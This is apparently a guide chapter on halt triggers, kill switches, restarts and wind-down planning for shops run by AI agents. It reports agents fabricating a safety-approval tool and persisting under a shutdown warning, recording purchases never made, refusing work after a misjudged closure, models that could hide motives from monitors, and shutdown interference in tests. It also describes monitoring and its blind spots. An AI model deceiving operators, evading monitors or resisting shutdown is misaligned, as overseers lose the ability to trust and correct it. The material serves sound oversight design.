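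When to halt also depends on the purpose of the business. Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, blamed the losses on Luna's lenient management and lack of business intuition. He also told reporters that the lab designed its oversight to let Luna show what it could do, not to steer it in real time. For a research company, $38,800 may be a reasonable price for five months of evidence about AI managers. An operator running the shop for income would have had good reason to intervene sooner.

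### Why the agent's own reports are weak evidence

A trigger is only as reliable as the figures it uses, and an agent may supply false ones. In one case in Andon Labs' report, an employee asked a vending agent built on GPT-5 how it was using Amazon. The agent described a script that logged in to the company's account, filled the shopping cart and stopped before placing the order so that a person could approve it, but the agent had no such tool.

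Axel challenged the agent several times. The agent said the script didn't appear in the list of tools because it ran on a separate server. When Axel asked for the tool's name and inputs, the agent invented those too, in convincing technical detail. Axel then warned the agent that it might be shut down and asked if it was completely sure. The agent offered to stop using the tool but never admitted that the tool didn't exist. It then asked for someone to buy an Apple Watch for $299.

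The invented tool is especially worrying because it was supposed to be a safety control. An operator who asked the agent whether a person approved each purchase would have received a detailed, reassuring answer. A human did have to complete purchases, but the agent's description was not evidence of this. Asking again would not have helped, since each question produced more invented detail. The operator could have found out by checking the software's list of tools and the log of which ones the agent had used.

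Newer agents still make such errors. In 2026, *Fortune*'s staff gave the purchasing agent Vendo dozens of requests at once. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made, according to Lichtenberg. It then ordered everything the night before the conference. This looks more like confusion than deception, but a trigger that relied on Vendo's notes would have failed either way.

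An agent's honest estimates can also mislead. Luna calculated that Andon Market needed to make about $500 a day to break even, Accounting Today reports. If the $500 is sales and the goods cost half their selling price, the shop would keep $7,500 in a 30-day month, which would pay the rent but leave nothing for wages. The $500 may instead be what is left after the cost of goods, and an operator would need to know which it is before using the figure as a threshold.

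Triggers should therefore use records that the agent does not write.

| What the agent reports | Record to check it against |
|---|---|
| Cash balance | Figures taken directly from the bank |
| Goods ordered | The supplier's confirmation |
| Stock on the shelves | A count by staff |
| Refunds paid | The card processor's records |
| Opening hours kept | Times at which staff opened the till |

A mismatch between the agent's notes and other records can itself be a trigger. If the notes list ten orders and suppliers have confirmed only seven, the software can alert a person before anyone relies on the other three. The threshold should allow for small differences, which are normal because confirmations arrive late and staff miscount.

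### Monitoring by people and models

An agent can make a promise in a chat message that does not appear in bank records, so a person or a program has to read the messages. According to Andon Labs' 2025 report, staff monitoring the lab's seven vending machines could read almost every conversation with customers, but could not keep up with the agents' other output, including their reasoning, tool use and messages to each other.

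The lab therefore used language models to monitor the agents in two ways. Oversight agents looked for obvious misbehaviour as it happened. To save money, each oversight agent received only a short run of messages, and the runs overlapped so that the break between them would not split an important exchange. From time to time, the lab gave a reasoning model much longer stretches of the history to search for problems that develop slowly.

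The oversight agents often could not tell whether a statement was true because the relevant facts were not in the messages they saw. The same limit could hide a slow loop. If a monitor reads 50 messages at a time and the agent repeats an order every 80, no batch would contain two of the orders, so each would look normal. The longer review might find the pattern, but only after the money was spent. A program that counts orders in the payment records would catch the third one immediately and cost almost nothing to run.

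To learn what the agents were thinking, Andon Labs also asked them to reflect on their goals every day and gave them a place for private notes. It monitored these notes, though it told the agents that nobody else could see them. Agents built on reasoning models also had to summarise their reasoning. The lab acknowledged that a more capable model could realise people were reading its output and omit its real motives from the summary. A summary that mentions no wrongdoing is therefore poor evidence that an agent is behaving well. If an agent does admit wrongdoing, the admission deserves an immediate check.

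Counts of orders and payments are reliable enough to trigger automatic restrictions on the agent. A language model's warning about a suspicious message is less reliable, so it might only alert a person at first, or hold the related payment.

The operator also needs to notice when the monitor fails, since a broken monitor sends no warnings and the lack of warnings can be mistaken for a quiet day. In the example shop, the monitor could send a signal every minute, and the software could put the agent in close-only mode after five minutes without one. The operator can test this by switching the monitor off during a quiet hour and timing how long the agent can keep placing new orders.

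## Kill switches: who may stop the agent, what is stopped and in what order

After a halt trigger fires, "stopping" the agent can mean any of four actions. An operator who takes the wrong one may leave the agent still buying stock or the shop unable to sell any.

| Action | What the operator does | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Prevents the program from starting another cycle | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and payments already sent |
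| Revoke its access | Cancels the agent's passwords, cards and keys | The model's output, though its requests now fail |
| End its processes | Shuts down the running programs | Subscriptions and open orders, and any copy on another server |
| Suspend the business | Stops trading | Rent, wages and, unless someone also stops it, the agent |

Revoking access is usually the surest way to contain a faulty agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that without access, the program around the model can no longer carry out the model's requests, whatever the model writes.

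Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. A shop's operator normally controls only the tool connections and the program's server. Halting an agent in one place can leave work under way in another. For example, if the model's developer cuts off the model, the program may still carry out an order it has already received. Halting the agent in any of these places does not recall messages already sent or undo completed payments.

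### A stop without a fallback

John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, could not buy mugs at Andon Market in June 2026 because the shop's agent, Luna, was offline. A customer there picks up a corded phone and tells Luna what they are buying, and Luna creates the sale on a nearby iPad with a card reader, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Without Luna, there was no sale on the iPad to pay for, and staff had no authority to take money any other way.

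The Next Web reports that during the two weeks of emails that followed, the customers received contradictory instructions and sometimes no reply. A business can cheaply remedy any stop, deliberate or not, with a second card reader that works without the agent, a printed price list, and a written rule that staff may sell at the marked price whenever the agent is off.

### The safe state

Stopping a business should leave it in a safe state, in which it makes no new commitments but still meets its urgent duties. How hard this is depends on the system. Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop.

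| Kind | Typical case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Somebody has to press the button |
| Sequenced | Chemical plant | An abrupt stop can itself cause an accident |
| Networked | Railway | Stopping one train affects the others on the line |
| Agentic | AI agent | Several companies control the parts, and the agent may work around the stop |

Shutting down a shop run by an AI agent is more like shutting down a chemical plant than stopping the agent alone, because some of the shop's work has to continue and the steps have to happen in the right order.

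Stopping one part of a system can be dangerous if that part was keeping the rest safe. In July 2013 a fire broke out on the locomotive of an oil train parked above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters followed railway instructions and shut down the engine, which had been supplying the air brakes. The brakes slowly lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it has stopped. The stakes in a shop are far lower, but an operator should still find out what depends on the agent before switching it off.

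### Stopping the example shop, step by step

Suppose an employee of the example shop notices a third delivery of the same candles and presses the switch at 2 p.m. The agent has five open orders worth $2,000, two sub-agents, a dozen unsent emails and a list of scheduled jobs.

| Step | Action | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block new commitments | The software refuses orders, contracts, discounts, store credit and job offers | The agent orders more candles on 30 days' credit |
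| 2. Freeze payment credentials | The operator's software freezes the agent's cards and cancels its bank and wallet access | The agent pays a supplier by another route |
| 3. Hold outgoing messages | Emails and texts wait for a person, and calls go to the caretaker | The agent promises a customer $500 of credit by email |
| 4. Cancel scheduled jobs and sub-agents | The software deletes timers and stops every other running agent | A 2 a.m. reminder starts the agent again |
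| 5. Preserve records | The software copies logs, notes, messages and open orders to storage the agent cannot edit | Nobody can tell what the shop has promised |
| 6. Hand over to the caretaker | A named person receives the list of open business and the authority to deal with it | Customers and suppliers get no answer |

A single command can start the first three steps, which should take effect within the same minute because each closes a gap that the others leave. An agent with a frozen card can still buy on credit, and one that has lost its ordering tool can still order by email.

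The operator should investigate the cause only after these steps, since Knight Capital's staff made the firm's losses worse by trying to fix the program while it was still trading.

Merchants can still collect payments approved before 2 p.m., even from a frozen card, so the caretaker needs a list of those that have not yet settled.

In step 4, the software has to find every running copy of the agent. A sub-agent on another server may have its own password and keep working after the lead agent has stopped. The operator therefore needs a register of each agent, its server and its access, and the software should block any unregistered agent from starting.

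The operator should save the agent's records before ending its main process, because shutting down a program can destroy unsaved data. Perez warns that cutting the power can corrupt the logs needed to reconstruct events. Writing each action to an outside log as it happens is safer, because it leaves little to copy in an emergency.

None of this reduces what the shop already owes. Of the $2,000 in open orders, suppliers have sent goods worth $700 and are still preparing the other $1,300. The entry in the exposure ledger falls to $700 only if the caretaker contacts the suppliers the same afternoon and they agree to cancel the unsent orders.

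The caretaker also needs limits. In the example shop, the caretaker may sell at marked prices, refund up to $100 per customer and spend up to $200 a week on essentials. Anything larger needs the operator's approval. Suppliers and the landlord should have the caretaker's name before anything goes wrong, because otherwise they may keep writing to the agent's email address.

### What has to keep running

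| Duty | Arrangement that works without the agent |
|---|---|
| Wages | The operator's payroll service pays from an account the agent cannot use |
| Refunds | The caretaker pays them through the card processor |
| Refrigeration | A thermostat controls it, and a temperature alarm calls a person |
| Fire and burglar alarms | They connect directly to a monitoring company and a keyholder |
| Electricity, internet and insurance | The operator pays by direct debit |
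| Customer and official enquiries | Phone calls and email go to the caretaker |

Operators can easily overlook how utilities are paid for. At the Andon Café in Stockholm, the agent Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts. If an agent's card pays for the electricity, freezing that card could eventually cut the power to the fridges. Before the shop opens, the operator can list every bill that the agent's cards pay and move the essential ones to another account.

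Some held messages are also urgent, such as a note telling a supplier that milk arrived warm or an allergy warning for a customer. The caretaker should therefore go through the queue within an hour or so, and an automatic reply can give customers a phone number in the meantime.

### Who may stop the agent

It makes sense to let many people stop the agent but very few restart it. In the previous section's example, an hour in close-only mode cost the shop $50 in lost profit, while a stuck agent spent $7,200 an hour. At those rates, 144 false alarms of an hour each would cost the shop as much as one hour with a stuck agent.

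| Who | May stop the agent | May restart it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee on duty | Yes | No |
| Automatic trigger | Yes | No |
| Caretaker | Yes | No |
| Operator's named manager | Yes | Yes, with a second person's agreement |
| The agent itself | Yes | No |
| Customer | No, but may report a problem to a person | No |

California's safety rules for oil refineries are stricter. Any employee may recommend shutting down a unit, but only the qualified operator in charge may order it. That makes sense because a badly executed shutdown can release toxic gas. In a shop with a working till and a caretaker, a mistaken stop does little damage, so an employee can stop the agent without waiting.

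People who have the authority to stop something may not use it. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This suggests that a sign beside a button is not enough, though one quick response doesn't prove that the campaign worked.

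Employees of an autonomous business have a further reason to hesitate before switching off the agent, because it may be the manager that sets their shifts. Luna, for example, hired the staff at Andon Market and later recommended dismissing one of them. The operator should promise in writing that nobody will lose pay or hours for stopping the agent in good faith, and should keep the agent out of any decision about the conduct of an employee who stops it.

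**Wrongful stops.** If anyone can use a kill switch, some people may press it as a prank. To avoid this, Washington's transit authority did not publicise the stop buttons on its escalators. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. A shop can avoid this dilemma by putting the button in a staff area and recording who presses it.

Stop commands sent by chat are riskier. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. A stop command should go to software that checks the sender's login. It should never delete anything or give the sender new powers, so that an impostor who gets through can interrupt the business but not take it over.

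People also need to know that the switch has worked. On a London Underground train in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response and climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers. A light or text message in the shop could confirm that the agent has stopped, and the message could also give the caretaker's number. Without confirmation, an employee might start unplugging equipment, including the card reader.

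**Stops by other companies.** An agent can also stop because a developer withdraws the model it runs on. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Worldwide access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. If the example shop's agent had run only on Fable 5, the shop would have gone 19 days without a manager while paying about $5,000 in rent. An operator can reduce this risk by testing the agent on another developer's model in advance, though the caretaker would still have to cover the changeover.

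### Restarting

Aviation has the clearest rules on restarting. When American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, they set no date for its return. They lifted the order 20 months later, after specifying the repairs that every aircraft needed before it could fly again. A shop can likewise require evidence that somebody has fixed the fault before the agent restarts.

For the example shop, the conditions could be:

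1. The operator has found the cause and can reproduce the fault in a test.
2. The repaired agent passes the same test without access to real money.
3. The exposure ledger matches bank records and suppliers' confirmations.
4. The agent's notes include everything the caretaker did during the stop.
5. A second person has agreed to the restart.

The fourth condition is needed because the agent's stored notes still describe the shop as it was at 2 p.m. on the day of the stop. If the caretaker has cancelled an order for 150 candles because the shop already has too many, the agent may see only that the candles never came and order them again.

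Old messages and jobs can cause similar trouble. If the software releases a week of held emails at once, customers may receive offers that have expired. The caretaker should delete whatever is out of date before the agent restarts. The operator should also issue new passwords and cards in case someone stole the old ones. For the first few days after the restart, the operator should approve every payment.

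If nobody finds the cause of the problem, the operator has to choose between restarting the agent with tighter limits, replacing it and closing the business. Restarting may be reasonable if a repeat would cost at most $200, but not if it could cost $20,000.

### Drills

An operator cannot know that a switch works until someone has used it. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. Those pilots have training, a clear rule and the means to obey it, so a shop assistant who has never touched the switch is unlikely to do better.

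A drill in the example shop could take an hour on a quiet morning:

1. An employee who has had no warning receives a description of a fault and decides what to do.
2. After the stop, a tester tries to make the agent place an order, pay $1, send an email and run a scheduled job. All four attempts should fail.
3. The employee sells an item and refunds it without the agent.
4. The caretaker finds the next wage date and the list of open orders.
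5. The manager restarts the agent and checks that no old messages go out.

The most useful result of a drill is the time between the decision to stop and the agent's last action. At the stuck agent's rate of $120 a minute, an eight-minute delay could lose $960. The operator should repeat the drill whenever the agent gets a new tool, card or sub-agent, because the stop command might not cover it.

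### How often harmful AI is stopped

Perez also used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to study how often anyone stops AI systems that cause harm. Perez developed the coding rules on 80 of the database's 1,480 incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then each coded the remaining 1,400 without seeing the other's answers.

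The models first filtered for incidents in which AI was central to the harm, leaving 1,213. They then recorded what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled disagreements by rules fixed in advance and personally decided those that involved agents or physical harm.

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came from several sources.

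| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Decision by a private organisation, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| Order from a government agency | 58 |
| Court order | 41 |
| Cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| Technical cutoff within the system | 32 |

The 80% figure does not mean that four in five faulty AI systems keep running. The coding rules did not count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. When a security robot ran into a child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but the incident is still coded as having no stop. The database also mostly contains failures that became public. If an operator quietly stops an agent before it does any damage, nobody is likely to report it.

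The coding was also uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of cases, but they would often have agreed by chance because the answer for most incidents was "no stop". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), was 0.46 for that question and 0.32 for whether a stop would have been possible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five.

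Despite these weaknesses, the study identifies two problems that matter to a shop. In 340 of the incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't, which is the failure that drills address. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but Perez judged that legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. The legal share depends partly on counting deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps.

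The pattern was different for systems that act on their own, where 30 of the 35 cases with something missing lacked the technology. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about shops. An operator already has the legal right to switch off its own agent. The employee on duty is more likely to lack that authority, as happened at Andon Market.

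### What the law requires

Few AI laws require anyone to be able to stop a system. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, a California law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law cover stopping a system while it is running. None of the 40 fully specifies the order of a shutdown, what to preserve or when to restart.

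Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, must build this in. The deployer, the business that uses the system, must assign people to oversee it. Under article 26(5), a deployer with reason to believe the system presents a risk must suspend its use. The act doesn't define a safe state or specify who in the business may press the button.

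The requirement applies only to high-risk systems, which include those used for certain purposes in recruitment, staff management, credit scoring and education. It would normally not cover an agent that only buys candles and sets prices, but it probably covers one that screens job applicants or helps decide on dismissals. The Andon Café could be covered if Mona chose among the people who answered its job advertisements. Operators also need to check the start date, because the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

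The United States has no equivalent federal law. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. Supporters quoted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, argue that no current law guarantees that the largest developers can do this.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. The bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, when offered to others, earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or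 shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

No shop would come near those thresholds, but the bill could still affect one indirectly, because an order to shut down a model would also stop every business agent that runs on it. The bill would not help an operator stop a single agent, so the operator would still have to rely on its own software and contracts for that.

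### Assets the operator cannot freeze

A bank can freeze an account at its owner's request, but cryptocurrency often has no equivalent. Anyone with a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend the money in it. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, explain that generally nobody can freeze the wallet or reverse a payment from it. They cite an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000, which a kill switch could not have recovered after the transfer.

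The company behind a custodial wallet, however, holds the keys and can block payments. Exchanges can also refuse to convert coins into ordinary money, and the issuers of some stablecoins, which are digital coins tied to a currency such as the dollar, can freeze them. An operator who wants an agent to pay in cryptocurrency should normally choose a wallet, exchange or stablecoin with these controls.

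Suppose the example shop's agent has created its own wallet, put $5,000 in it and stored the key on its server. If that is the only copy of the key and the operator wipes the server to stop the agent, the $5,000 is lost for good. If the agent has saved another copy elsewhere, another program could still spend the money. Before deleting anything, the operator should therefore recover the key from the server and move the $5,000 to a new wallet whose key the agent has never had. Some services run agents on networks of protected computers that even the operator cannot inspect, and there the operator may be unable to recover the key.

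A wallet that requires two of three keys for each payment avoids most of this. The agent has one key, the operator's payment software has another, and the operator keeps a backup offline. For an everyday purchase, the agent signs and the software adds its signature if the payment is within the limits. After a stop, the operator can move the money without the agent, using the software's key and the backup.

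Money locked in a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, is harder to recover. Usually nobody, including its creator, can change the program after launch. Marino and Juels recommend research into kill switches for contracts that agents launch. Until such switches exist, a shop has little reason to let its agent create a smart contract.

Ordinary accounts can cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. An agent that opens a wholesaler account, a web domain or a social media page may be the only one with the password. The operator can require the agent to register each account with a company email address outside the agent's control, so that a person can always reset the password. The caretaker will need these accounts to cancel orders and tell customers what has happened.

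### Stopping without the agent's cooperation

Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in controlled tests, although Andon Labs saw no agent refuse maintenance or shutdown in its 2025 deployments. The company's experience covers only seven vending machines and older models, and the tests used artificial situations, so they don't show how often agents would interfere in a real shop. The operator can design a switch without settling this question, because even a well-meaning agent may fail to stop if it misreads the instruction, forgets it, or takes it for another trick by a customer.

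The switch should work through things the agent cannot change: the software that carries out its requests, the cards and passwords it uses, and the server it runs on. The agent should not be able to access the switch's settings or create new credentials for itself.

The agent can still help with the handover after it loses access. The operator could give it two minutes to list the promises it has made and the customers who are waiting. The software would then end the process, even if the agent had not finished. The list might include something that no log shows, such as a discount agreed over the phone, so the caretaker would check each item against other records.

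## Wind-down plans and the money to carry them out

A business does not end just because the agent running it is switched off or announces that the business has closed. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. In one run, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that its stock had arrived as soon as the delivery date came, but the goods arrived later that day, so its attempts to fill the machine failed. It looked for a support team that did not exist, then sent a formal notice that the business was closing.

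The simulation went on charging the $2 daily fee. The agent took this for theft and wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It refused all further work, writing that the business was dead and the FBI had its assets. By its own count, it had lost $24 and had $476 left, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

The agent had no good reason to close, since it only needed to check its stock again later. It also had no way to close. Its tools let it order goods, send emails and restock the machine, but none of them could end the fee. The simulation stopped early only if an agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row, a rule this agent had misread as ten days without sales. In a real shop, the fee would be rent or a subscription, and it would continue until somebody ended the contract under its terms. The operator therefore has to settle in advance who may decide to close,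 which contracts that person must end, when the last charge is due and where any remaining money goes.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and *AutoVend* (2026) lists a successor to the test, Vending-Bench 2, which runs for a simulated year. A stronger model would probably have waited for the delivery, but it could not have stopped the fee either.

### Wind-down and its neighbours

| Event | What happens | In the example shop |
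|---|---|---|
| Halt | The agent cannot act, perhaps only for an afternoon | The caretaker sells candles, and the lease and jobs continue |
| Sale | A new owner takes over a business that carries on | The buyer takes the stock and the lease, and may keep the agent |
| Wind-down | The business ends its activities by plan while it can still pay what it owes | The shop sells its stock, pays its staff and leaves the premises |
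| Insolvency | The business cannot pay its debts | The landlord, staff and customers compete for what is left |
| Dissolution | The company itself ceases to exist in law | No company remains to hold a lease or a bank account |

A halt can become a wind-down if nobody can repair the agent, and the company becomes insolvent if its money runs out before the wind-down is finished. Dissolution is normally the last step, and the legal procedure depends on the country and on whether the company has paid its debts.

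A sale is often the best outcome for staff and customers, and Skyfall AI's purchases show that small online businesses can find buyers. But a sale is a poor basis for a wind-down plan, because a buyer may take months to appear and the shop has to pay rent in the meantime.

### What a wind-down plan contains

The most detailed public guidance comes from the FCA, which publishes a Wind-down Planning Guide for the British financial firms it regulates. In April 2022, the FCA's *Observations on wind-down planning* reviewed how some of the largest of those firms had applied the guide. It found widespread weaknesses, and most of the plans were at an early stage.

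These expectations apply to FCA-regulated firms, such as brokers, lenders and payment companies, which must keep enough money and staff to close in an orderly way. A shop that sells candles has no such duty, whether a person or an agent runs it. An operator can still use the same method, since the questions are much the same.

The guidance is still in use. The FCA's *Handbook Notice 142* (2026) records small amendments to the guide in June 2026, part of a clean-up of superseded material. Linklaters' *FCA criticises how e-money and payments firms manage risk* reports that none of the 14 payment and e-money firms in a 2025 review fully met the regulator's expectations. If regulated firms with compliance departments struggle to write a workable plan, an operator should not expect to write one in the week the shop fails.

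*Wind-down plans demystified*, by the accountancy firm PKF, lists nine parts of a wind-down plan. Five of the subjects the FCA's material covers matter most to a shop.

| Part | Good practice in financial firms | In the example shop |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | A figure at which the board must consider closing | Cash falls to the cost of closing |
| Timetable | Daily forecasts for two weeks, weekly ones to month three, then monthly | Eight weeks from decision to final bill |
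| Cash needs | Every payment in and out, starting from a worse balance than today's | The reserve calculated below |
| Key people | Bonuses for staff who stay, and cover for those who leave | A caretaker and a deputy |
| Communications | Messages written in advance, with dates for sending them | Letters to the landlord, staff, suppliers and customers |

**Triggers.** Some firms in the 2022 review had only a verbal description of when they would close, and others had chosen a figure without working out what closing would cost. The FCA says a firm that needs £5 million to wind down should consider doing so when its cash falls to £5 million. The board must then explain why the firm should carry on, but the firm does not close automatically.

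A forecast gives earlier warning. If the example shop needs $45,000 to close, has $51,000 and is losing $1,000 a week, it will reach the trigger in six weeks. The operator can use that time to approach the landlord while the shop still has something to offer.

**Dependence on the operator.** Many firms assumed that their parent company would help them close. The FCA wants plans that also work if the parent has failed, and it doubted that a firm could transfer contracts from its parent during a wind-down. An autonomous shop may depend on its parent for nearly everything. If Andon Labs failed, for example, Andon Market could not close in an orderly way.

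Some financial groups put their staff and shared contracts into a separate service company with its own money, which can keep working after another part of the group fails. This would be excessive for a single shop. An operator with ten shops might find it useful for payroll and software, but should leave each shop's lease with that shop's own company.

**Communications.** Firms tend to overlook communications in their wind-down plans, according to Reichman in *FCA points to communication failures in firms' wind-down strategies*. In an autonomous shop, the agent usually sends the messages, and someone may have just switched it off. A person therefore needs the contact list, the passwords for the website and email, and drafts that are complete except for the date. Staff should hear before customers do, and the landlord should hear before the news can reach a local newspaper.

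### Closing in phases

The order of events in a wind-down matters as much as the money. JPG Store, a marketplace for NFTs (unique digital items recorded on a blockchain), opened in 2021 and closed in 2026 because it was no longer sustainable to run. Its closure is a good example of close-only mode, although the business was run by people rather than AI agents. JPG Store published one date for restrictions to begin, 23 April, and another for the complete shutdown, 23 May.

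| Switched off on 23 April | Still available until 23 May |
|---|---|
| Listing an item for sale | Buying an item already listed, or cancelling the listing |
| Making an offer | Accepting or cancelling an existing offer |
| Starting a loan | Repaying an existing loan |
| Creating new NFTs | Withdrawing items and money from smart contracts |

JPG Store stopped customers from making new commitments that might outlast the marketplace, but let them finish existing ones. Loans ran to their agreed expiry, and the *Shutdown FAQ* said they couldn't be extended because nobody could change the terms of an existing loan. After 23 May the website would show only a closing notice. Anything left in a smart contract would survive, but its owner would need another marketplace or a command-line tool to retrieve it, a serious obstacle for someone who has never used such a tool.

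The notice also mistakenly called the restricted phase a "14-day period", although its own dates are 30 days apart and BeInCrypto's *Leading Cardano NFT Marketplace JPG Store Announces Shutdown* (2026) reported that users had 30 days. Customers who believed the shorter figure would only have hurried, but if the notice had overstated the period, some would have missed the deadline.

JPG Store had an easier task than a shop would. Its users held the keys to their own digital wallets, so it never held most of their property, and its notices mention no lease, stock or staff. The notices also describe only the plan for the closure, not how it went.

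The example shop could copy the sequence. On the first day, the software blocks supplier orders, gift card sales and advance orders, while the caretaker keeps selling the stock on the shelves for immediate payment. Each kind of promise needs its own last date, set by subtracting the time needed to fulfil it from the closing date. If framed prints take three weeks to arrive and the shop closes on 30 June, the last day to accept an order for one is 9 June. If the shop accepted print orders until 30 June, it would owe customers prints it could no longer hand over.

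### The example shop's reserve

The wind-down reserve is money that the agent cannot spend, kept to pay for closing the business. All the amounts here are assumptions.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leaving the lease | $24,000 |
| Notice and final pay for two employees | $15,000 |
| Owed to customers | $4,000 |
| Accountant, filings and clearing the premises | $7,000 |
| **Cost of closing** | **$50,000** |
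| Less stock sold at a quarter of its $20,000 cost | −$5,000 |
| **Reserve** | **$45,000** |

Subtracting this from the operator's $100,000 gives the shop's $55,000 loss limit. The $24,000 for the lease equals three months' rent and has to cover all payments to the landlord after the decision to close, including rent during the closing sale. Wages during the sale come out of the $15,000, because the employees work through their notice.

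A firm can run out of cash during a wind-down even if it starts with more than the total net cost. In the FCA's made-up example, a firm starts its wind-down with £80 million and finishes with £36 million, so the wind-down appears to cost £44 million. But the firm pays most of its bills before it sells its assets, and by the fourth month it has only £4 million left, so it needed £76 million to get that far. The example shop can also check how low its cash would fall during a wind-down.

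| When | Event | Cash in or out | Reserve left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Caretaker takes over | | $45,000 |
| Week 1 | Refunds to customers | −$4,000 | $41,000 |
| Week 1 | One month's rent | −$8,000 | $33,000 |
| Weeks 1 to 4 | Closing sale | +$5,000 | $38,000 |
| Week 4 | Notice and final pay | −$15,000 | $23,000 |
| Week 5 | Payment to end the lease | −$16,000 | $7,000 |
| Week 8 | Accountant, filings and clearing | −$7,000 | $0 |

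The plan works but leaves no spare cash. If a dealer buys all the stock but doesn't pay until week 10, the shop will be $5,000 short when the last bills arrive in week 8. An operator who doesn't want to depend on the sale should hold the full $50,000 and accept a loss limit of $50,000.

The $55,000 loss limit protects the reserve only if the operator counts stock as money already spent. Suppose the accounts instead value unsold candles at the $20,000 they cost. When the recorded loss reaches $55,000, the shop has $45,000 of assets, but only $25,000 of that is cash. It is therefore $20,000 short of its $45,000 reserve when it needs the money to wind down.

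In cash terms, the agent may use only another $15,000 after the opening stock and setup, which is less than two months' rent. The shop therefore has to cover most of its costs from sales almost immediately. The operator should find out whether that is realistic before signing the lease, while a smaller shop or more funding is still an option.

The reserve has to grow with what the business owes. Selling $3,000 of gift cards adds $3,000 to the bank balance, but it also adds $3,000 to the cost of closing because the business now owes goods to the buyers. The agent should therefore have no more to spend than before. The FCA's *Assessing liquidity for orderly wind-down* (2022), which covers ten insurance brokers, recommends reviewing the wind-down plan every year or after a major change. An agent can take on hundreds of new obligations in a year, so a shop's software should recalculate the reserve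 daily from the exposure ledger.

### If the landlord refuses, or the stock won't sell

Two of the figures depend on the landlord and the buyers of the stock, who have not agreed to anything. The table assumes the shop closes with 24 months left on its lease.

| Case | Reserve needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | $45,000 | $0 |
| Nobody buys the stock | $50,000 | $5,000 |
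| The landlord wants six months' rent | $69,000 | $24,000 |
| Both | $74,000 | $29,000 |
| The landlord insists on all 24 months | $213,000 | $168,000 |

A landlord who won't end the lease early can make the plan unworkable, while worthless stock is a smaller problem. Apart from the lease, closing costs $21,000 after the stock sale, so the reserve is $21,000 plus $8,000 for each month's rent the landlord receives. At nine months, the reserve is $93,000, which leaves only $7,000 of the operator's investment to lose. At ten months, it is $101,000, which is more than the operator invested, so the shop could not afford to close even on the day it opened.

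Whether a landlord would accept three months' rent instead of the 24 months promised in the lease depends largely on who signed it. Suppose the tenant is a separate company with no guarantor, $45,000 in cash and $5,000 to come from stock. If the landlord refuses and the company becomes insolvent, $15,000 in final pay and $7,000 in fees might come out first, leaving $28,000 to divide between the landlord, who claims $192,000, and the customers, who claim $4,000. In a proportional split the landlord would get about $27,400, slightly more than the $24,000 on offer.

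But formal insolvency usually costs more than an orderly closure. If the fees exceed $10,500, the landlord gets more money, and gets it sooner, by accepting the $24,000. The law may rank or limit these claims differently, so this comparison is only a rough guide to the bargaining. It suggests that the landlord could plausibly accept $24,000, but the operator can't safely assume so. A landlord who holds the operator's personal guarantee has much less reason to settle.

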